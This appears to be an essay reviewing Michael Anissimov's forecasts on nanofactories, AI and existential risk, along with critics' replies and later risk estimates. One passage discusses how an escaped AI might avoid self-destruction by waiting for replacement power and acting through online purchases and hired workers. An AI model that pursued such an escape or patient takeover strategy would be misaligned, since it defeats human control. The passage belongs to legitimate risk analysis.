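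Hall called the result "Zeno's Factory". Suppose the first step takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds two years, however many steps there are. If every doubling took a year, 28 doublings would take 28 years, but on Hall's schedule they would take just under two. In principle, the factory's size would approach infinity at a definite date, but resources and the speed of light would limit it in practice. Hall thought the most important limit would be the supply of designs for each new generation.

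Hall then made a more dramatic prediction than Anissimov's. He guessed that once people had a nanofactory as complex as the one Anissimov described, they would be "within a month of replacing the entire infrastructure of the Earth". One vast, integrated machine would replace farms, roads and cities, and anything a person asked for would ooze out of the nearest wall. A separate countertop factory would seem quaint. Anissimov had imagined most homes in one country receiving a nanofactory within a month, while their owners went on living in much the same world.

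Both men expected an advanced nanofactory to transform the world very quickly, and they disagreed mainly about the years before it. Hall's version gives the public more warning but makes the final month more dangerous, because whoever finished that factory a few weeks before a rival could gain an overwhelming industrial lead. His licences and supervised desktop machines would not prevent this, and his belief that the major powers would leave the existing order alone is hard to reconcile with such a large advantage. An energy shortage might make that month considerably longer in either man's scenario.

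### Aaronson refuses a seat

Long before this exchange, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned whether anybody could usefully prepare for such events. Lifeboat, which was promoting a "space ark" as insurance against nanorobots that might destroy all life on Earth, had invited him to join its scientific advisory board. In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) gave three reasons for declining. First, he distrusted predictions of specific technologies, especially ones that a science fiction writer might invent, and thought the risk of grey goo was small. Second, he had no idea whether precautions against such unlikely events would help or do harm. Third, he considered climate change, nuclear proliferation and the loss of forests and fresh water more pressing.

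To illustrate the second reason, he joked that launching the ark might alert hostile aliens, whom humanity could defeat only with the grey goo it had outlawed. Freitas made the same point seriously when he warned that a ban on research would delay defences. The point applies especially to a singleton, which might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent, and much less to cheap measures such as keeping track of what laboratories can do.

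A reader objected that the possible consequences were so enormous that even a tiny chance of improving them deserved some thought. Aaronson had already partly answered this. Larger stakes do not help people decide what to do when they cannot tell whether an action raises or lowers a risk. He had said he could not compare the chance of building a working ark with the chance that its antimatter engine would destroy the Earth at launch.

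### The forecasts and the record

In his Lifeboat report, Anissimov predicted that by 2020, and possibly as early as 2010, people would know enough to build a desktop nanofactory. This would require understanding carbon chemistry, self-copying machinery and how to position very small parts precisely. He was forecasting knowledge, so the absence of a nanofactory in 2020 does not refute him. But according to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the project whose definition Hall had quoted, the first known attempt to comprehensively describe an experimental route to such a machine came in 2025. If specialists were still setting out a possible route then, they lacked the knowledge Anissimov expected by 2020.

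The Lifeboat Foundation's blog post about the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, dated 18 February 2007 by the foundation, made a more reckless prediction. It said that microscopic killing machines built by molecular manufacturing would "definitely become a risk by 2015–2020", but by 2020 nobody had the factories to make them.

Readers had objected to the date immediately. One gave up on the blog over it and warned that investors who lost money on such estimates would refuse to fund the technology when it really was mature. Another pointed out that designing molecular machines on a computer was very different from doing the laboratory work. A defender of the post called molecular nanotechnology between 2015 and 2025 "feasible if not quite likely", a more cautious estimate that has also proved too early. The same commenter thought the field needed visionary reports more than hands-on research.

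Hall's 2009 guess of 20 years does not run out until 2029. In *Foresight with peripheral vision*, he also expected the 2010s to be a decade of experiments with desktop fabricators, as the 1980s had been for personal computers. That was a good prediction, since cheap 3D printers did become popular with hobbyists. He also saw a "fairly straightforward path" from those machines to nanofactories, but nobody has built a nanofactory yet.

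The expected date has tended to move. A later Foresight Institute post was titled *Advanced nanofactories in twenty years?* *Nanotechnology's spring*, published in Works in Progress in 2020 or later, reported Hall's view that nanotechnology could bring unfathomably high living standards in "a decade or two, with the proper urgency". The condition about urgency makes that forecast hard to prove wrong.

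Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the subject in 2015 under the newer name "atomically precise manufacturing". Its account of Drexler's *Nanosystems* shows that Anissimov's frightening growth rates had a precedent. Drexler proposed production systems that could double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), while Anissimov assumed a nanofactory would take 15 hours to copy itself.

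It was also unclear whether anybody could build such a system. According to Open Philanthropy, a US National Academy of Sciences review committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a guide to real machines. The committee thought that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such manufacturing. A Royal Society report was more dismissive and found no evidence for these machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But that report covered the subject only briefly and seemed to address Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers.

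Open Philanthropy also interviewed five specialists, who generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work with only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, the physicist whose sceptical article Anissimov had once answered, doubted that engineers could get from soft biological machinery, such as folded DNA, to the hard machinery of *Nanosystems*. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous or socially transformative version might be possible within a decade, but only with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

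The interviewees were closer to Hall's view than to Anissimov's. They thought a sudden leap in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Five people are a small sample, but they included Phoenix, whose design Anissimov had used for the numbers in his explosion scenario. Phoenix and Drexler had little reason to play down the technology's potential. However, the interviewees were addressing only whether such a leap would be a surprise. A government could see a nanofactory coming for years and still be unprepared for how fast it multiplied.

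The length of that warning depends partly on why progress has been slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to reach it. Jones thought the science itself was difficult, though he estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. In 2015 the US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion, but there was no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing. If Drexler was right, a determined government could shorten the wait by funding one.

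## How did the blog rank AI against biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies?

Much of Anissimov's surviving work is about nanofactories, but he expected even more from AI. In his 2007 list *Top Ten Transhumanist Technologies*, he put artificial general intelligence (AI with open-ended learning and roughly human ability) first. Mind uploading came second, followed by megascale engineering, molecular manufacturing, self-replicating robots, cybernetics, space colonisation, gene therapy (together with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes), virtual reality and cryonics.

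He ranked the technologies by promise rather than danger, and he never explained how he measured it. His case for the top two depends on functionalism, the theory that a mind consists in what its parts do, not what they are made of. If functionalism is right, a computer could think, and a person could become a computer program by having their neurons replaced one by one with artificial ones. He seems to have put AI first because he thought it would let people turn sand into chips and chips into minds, until most of the matter in the solar system was conscious.

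Functionalism makes such things possible in principle, but it doesn't show how hard they are. Anissimov's evidence that they were close was weaker. He wrote that by many estimates the Blue Gene/P supercomputer already had more computing power than a human brain. For uploading, he cited an artificial copy of the hippocampus, but replacing one region of the brain falls far short of copying a person.

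He apparently ranked the things he wanted above the tools for getting them. Megascale engineering, which means building structures at least 1,000 km long, came third because he thought that leaving space empty deprived enormous numbers of people of worthwhile lives. But he expected the self-replicating robots in fifth place to do most of the building. He cited a NASA study of a 100-ton lunar factory that would copy itself once a year and grow to more than 100,000 tons in ten years. He also thought molecular manufacturing could provide every bodily upgrade he had listed.

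Anissimov ranked immortality first and superintelligence second in *Top Ten Cybernetic Upgrades Everyone Will Want*, a similar list of changes to the body that he expected people to adopt by 2050.

### The dangers in order

The 2007 entry on AI ends with a warning that machines without "empathic values" could bring "the doom of all". In 2004, Anissimov's *Immortalist Utilitarianism* had listed four main existential risks for the following 30 years, in rising order of probability and severity: an engineered virus, nuclear war, nanotechnology and a superintelligence indifferent to human beings. Bostrom's rough ranking of 2002 had put the misuse of nanotechnology first.

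Anissimov ranked the risks in a single order for both probability and severity, which is confusing, and he gave no probabilities. He placed nuclear war above an engineered virus, even though he thought nuclear war was unlikely to wipe out humanity. Presumably he considered it more likely than the virus, but then the list is not in order of severity.

Michael Anissimov, the blog's author, kept AI at the top of his ranking. In 2010, according to Digital Podcast, he told an interviewer that the Singularity was the biggest challenge facing humanity. He later titled a blog post "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity".

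### Biotechnology

Very little of the blog's writing on biotechnology survives. The fullest discussion is in the 2004 essay on nanotechnology, where Anissimov described three dangers that involve changing living things.

One was green goo, in which microbes, plants or animals enhanced with nanomachines spread out of control. Robert Freitas had designed an artificial red blood cell made of diamond that would let a person hold their breath for hours. Anissimov reasoned that if nanomachines could speed up breathing, they could also speed up other biological processes, including reproduction. Uncontrolled spread would be more likely if the machines copied themselves and passed from parent to offspring. He considered this a smaller danger than many of the others. It requires somebody to put self-copying machines into a breeding population, which a careful engineer would have little reason to do.

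He also worried about "person factories", which would grow millions of people a year in artificial wombs and perhaps shorten childhood to about a tenth of its normal length. That figure was a guess, and he told readers to ask a biologist. He also thought the human population was doubling every 30 years, but at the growth rate of the time it would have taken nearly 60. A factory producing a few million children a year would add only a few per cent to the world's births, so the danger is less overcrowding than what a government might do with a generation it had raised.

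Of the three dangers, Anissimov took enhanced intelligence most seriously. He argued that only "a few tweaks" to the brain separate people from chimpanzees, so a few more might produce somebody who could outwit any safeguard on nanofactories and design further improvements to their own brain. But a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that difference took millions of years to evolve, so he was probably too confident that any neurologist could help design the next step.

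Fandom's *Artificial life*, a page on a wiki about the future, preserves part of a blog post from 2006 or earlier. In it, Anissimov predicted that by 2020 a university laboratory with very little money would be able to create partly artificial microorganisms that could entirely displace natural ones. He called their escape "not only conceivable, but probable" and thought one of them might kill everybody on Earth. Another passage on the page, apparently also his, predicted that people would build bacteria from scratch by 2010.

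In 2010 the biologist Craig Venter's team put a synthetic genome into a bacterium, but they used an existing cell, and the passage had specifically required more than a synthetic genome. In 2020, no university laboratory could do what had been forecast for that year.

The only other trace is a recommendation in the blog post *WMD Risks and Consequence Mitigation (Under-implemented Singleton)* (2010), which praised him for "another good post" on engineered biological violence, written that August in response to a *Wall Street Journal* article. The word "another" suggests that he wrote about the subject more often than the surviving texts show.

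### Why AI came first

The 2004 essay presents AI partly as a consequence of nanotechnology. Anissimov argued that early AI researchers had failed because their computers were about as powerful as an insect's brain. He took 10^17 operations a second as the usual estimate for exceeding a human brain. Even a primitive nanocomputer would reach that speed while fitting in a shirt pocket and using ten watts. Ten billion times that computing power, enough to exceed all of humanity, might need a building-sized machine using a hundred gigawatts.

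Designers with this much power would not have to understand intelligence, because they could "brute force" the problem by trying huge numbers of designs until one worked. Anissimov thought such an unguided search would probably produce a mind without the complicated goals that make people benevolent. If that mind could control robots, it could improve its own hardware and software at machine speed, and it might eliminate humanity as a side effect of doing something else.

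Anissimov's argument is weakest on the search for a working mind design. Enough computing power to run a mind may not be enough to find one, and he did not estimate how many designs people would have to try. His largest computer could test ten billion candidates at once at the speed of a human brain, but nobody knows how many would fail for each success. His worry about goals is stronger, because even a well-guided search would tend to find whatever its designers tested for, and ability is much easier to test than benevolence.

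The argument also depends less on nanotechnology than he suggested. The supercomputer he mentioned in 2007 ran at about 10^15 operations a second, a hundredth of his 2004 threshold, yet he said that by many estimates it had already passed the brain. Computers built with ordinary chips have since far exceeded both figures. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors, released in 2022, can perform 10^17 low-precision operations a second, though they use about 70 kilowatts.

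He also argued that people would need a superintelligence to manage nanotechnology, and he expected one to be feasible within two decades. Programmers would have to specify the starting state of an AI that could understand and rewrite itself. He rejected other solutions because they would suffer from human error, irrationality and slowness. But people would also have to write the first AI, and by his own account they might get no chance to correct a mistake in it. His plan would therefore still be exposed to human error, concentrated in one project.

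In the later post on the Singularity, Anissimov based his argument on the complexity of human morality rather than on blind search. He wrote that ordinary morality is more complicated than it looks, and that an AI would not have it unless somebody did the hard work of programming it in. Without it, a powerful AI might harm people simply by ignoring what they need. For example, people would die if it altered the atmosphere or changed surface temperatures by more than a few dozen degrees.

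Munkittrick, a technology writer, replied in January 2011 with *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity* in Discover. He asked how an AI without hands would remove the atmosphere. He argued that an AI on a closed network would be trapped, and that if it escaped and launched the world's nuclear weapons, it would destroy the power stations it ran on. He saw nothing to fear until robots did all the work in the economy.

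This is a good objection to an overnight catastrophe, and Anissimov's post skipped the step Munkittrick asked about. It is much weaker against a slower catastrophe, because an AI that understood its dependence on power stations could wait until it had replacements, and people already bought goods and hired workers through computers in 2011. Munkittrick also assumed that developers would keep a powerful AI on a closed network, which would make it much less useful to them.

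All of this is hard to reconcile with Anissimov's claim, in his Lifeboat report, that nanofactories would be the most dangerous technology humanity had ever faced. He had AI in mind too, because the same report ends by naming superintelligence alongside nanotechnology arms races. Perhaps he meant that nanofactories would be the worst danger up to the time they appeared, and that superintelligence would come later. But his 2004 essay accepted that AI might arrive first.

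More probably, he used his strongest language for whichever danger he was describing. AI and molecular nanotechnology are also hard to rank separately, because a disaster involving both could count towards either. In 2004 he expected nanocomputers to lead to superintelligence, and in the later post he listed molecular nanotechnology among the things an advanced AI would develop.

### Extinction before ageing

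Anissimov told his readers, many of whom hoped to live for centuries, that they were giving their money to the wrong cause. In an August 2007 post, which Fight Aging!'s *The Lifeboat Viewpoint* quoted at length, he complained that people were obsessed with diets and with SENS, the biologist Aubrey de Grey's programme for repairing the damage of ageing, while ignoring the risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. He wrote that curing ageing shortly before humanity destroyed itself would be "worse than useless". He wanted people to deal with extinction risks first and to offer cryonics to anyone who could not wait.

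Anissimov explained this in the 2004 essay by comparing two ways to give away a million dollars. He supposed that the money would cover 2% of the cost of de Grey's research, which might have a 25% chance of producing a treatment for billions of people. Alternatively, it might reduce the chance of an existential disaster by one in a million. Because quadrillions of people might live in the future, he thought the second gift was better by a "shocking" margin, though he left the calculation to the reader.

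The comparison is less one-sided than he expected. If five billion people gained 5,000 years each, the gift to de Grey would be worth about 125 billion years of life on average. With one quadrillion future people, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would save a billion lives on average. If those people also lived for 5,000 years, the risk reduction would be worth 40 times as much as the research, but if they lived for 80 years, it would be worth less. A larger future population would restore its advantage. The result still depends on the one-in-a-million figure, and he gave no reason to think that a million dollars could buy that reduction.

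He guessed at several reasons why people preferred life extension anyway. They might think extinction very unlikely, doubt that they could do anything about it, or fear looking like prophets of doom. He also suggested a "loafer problem", in which everybody waits for somebody else to act.

Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer healthy lives, disagreed with him about history. It replied to the August post that people do notice such threats and organise against them as they become apparent, and that they more often overreact than underreact. That is reasonable for dangers that grow slowly in public view, but it does not answer Bostrom's argument that people learn mostly from disasters they survive.

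Fight Aging! had a better reply to the Lifeboat report, which closed with an appeal to life extensionists that Anissimov had also published on the blog. He advised them to put preventing extinction first for the sake of their own lifespans, which assumed that people would "eventually defeat" ageing. *Reducing Future Existential Risks Versus First Things First* called this "too damn optimistic". It argued that little research on ageing was being done, and that without an all-out effort even young readers would die of old age. It also expected a whole generation of longevity medicine to come before the first commercial molecular manufacturing.

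Fight Aging! was right on the narrow question of a reader's own lifespan. If the chance of extinction is one in a hundred, Anissimov's illustrative figure, it lowers a person's life expectancy by about 1%. Ageing, if nobody cures it, takes away nearly every year after their eighties or nineties. Extinction is the greater threat to an individual only if a cure for ageing is almost certain to arrive in time. The argument for putting extinction first is much stronger for people who care about future generations, but that is a moral argument, and Anissimov had presented his as advice about living longer.

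### Critics of the priority on AI

Anissimov worked for the Singularity Institute, which asked donors to treat AI as the most important risk. In 2010 the LessWrong user multifoliaterose challenged this in *Other Existential Risks*. The post argued that to justify this priority, the institute would have to compare the good people could do by working on AI with the good they could do by working on other risks, and that it had published no such comparison. It also argued that the intelligence of the institute's researchers was no substitute for a comparison, since brilliant people are often wrong outside their own subjects. The post recommended learning more about all the risks before choosing one. In 2014 multifoliaterose added that the criticisms no longer applied to the institute.

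The objection applies equally to Anissimov, whose 2004 ranking contained no numbers. One commenter suggested that AI might still deserve extra money because it was neglected. Governments already prepare for engineered diseases and nuclear war because smaller versions of those disasters are plausible and frightening, and these preparations also give some protection against the larger versions. In 2010, hardly anybody was preparing for a small AI disaster. But this shows only that AI was neglected, and work on a neglected problem can still achieve nothing. The later LessWrong post *against "AI risk"* asked why the community cared so much more about AI than about biological or nanotechnological disasters.

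The New Atlantis attacked Anissimov's attitude rather than his ranking. The science fiction writer Charles Stross had suggested there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily. Anissimov answered that he and his allies would do "whatever it takes, within reason" to get a good Singularity, adding, "If one country shuts us down, we go to another country." The magazine compared this to Marxism, arguing that when a goal is considered necessary, "within reason" soon comes to mean "by any means", which is the logic of "crusading totalitarianism".

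The comparison is overblown for a blogger who was asking readers to donate 5% of their income. But the passage does reveal a serious inconsistency. Anissimov had demanded global rules for nanofactories, with no exceptions for rogue states, yet he promised to move to whichever country had no rules on AI, which he considered the greater threat. He could have replied that a benevolent AI was the only lasting protection, so delaying it was dangerous too, but anybody building a careless AI could make the same argument.

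### Later rankings

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal survey. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, including a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from nanotechnology weapons and a 5% chance from superintelligent AI. The philosopher Toby Ord published his estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020. A summary by the website New Space Economy also gives the figures below for Ord and for the survey's engineered pandemics.

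| Threat | Anissimov, 2004: order of danger | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: extinction by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent or unaligned AI | 1st | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Nanotechnology | 2nd | 5% (weapons) | part of a group totalling 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 3rd | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered virus or pandemic | 4th | 2% | 1 in 30 |

The columns measure slightly different things, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. But AI ranks first or ties for first in all three, while nanotechnology and engineered disease have swapped places. Ord did not give nanotechnology its own number. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that he grouped it with permanent dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. The most likely reason for the swap is that biotechnology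 had advanced rapidly by 2020, and nanofactories had not.

In the 2008 answers, the median chance of at least a million deaths was 25% for nanotechnology weapons and 10% for AI. For a billion deaths, the medians were 10% and 5%. Respondents seem to have thought that nanotechnology could cause wars of many sizes, but that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everybody.

None of these numbers comes from a record of past cases, and critics have questioned Ord's in particular. He thought each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers that range surprisingly confident for such a subject. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts, argues that he did not adequately support his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

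By 2025 nanotechnology was receiving even less attention. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* opens with climate change, environmental damage, nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology.

Researchers have begun to test directly whether AI gives untrained people the skills they lack, which is one part of the biological risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 did not significantly change how many of them completed a core set of tasks. On computer-based problems, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory result suggests that practical skill was still an obstacle, contrary to Anissimov's forecast of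 cheap and easy artificial life by 2020. But the trial tested novices using models that are now more than a year old, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists.

People who work on AI safety still rate the overall danger as high. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who worry about present-day AI but do not expect human-level AI soon were unlikely to attend such a meeting.

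Outside that group, experts disagree about almost everything, including what counts as doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, called any figure a wild guess but thought such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. His view would reverse the order Anissimov chose in 2004.
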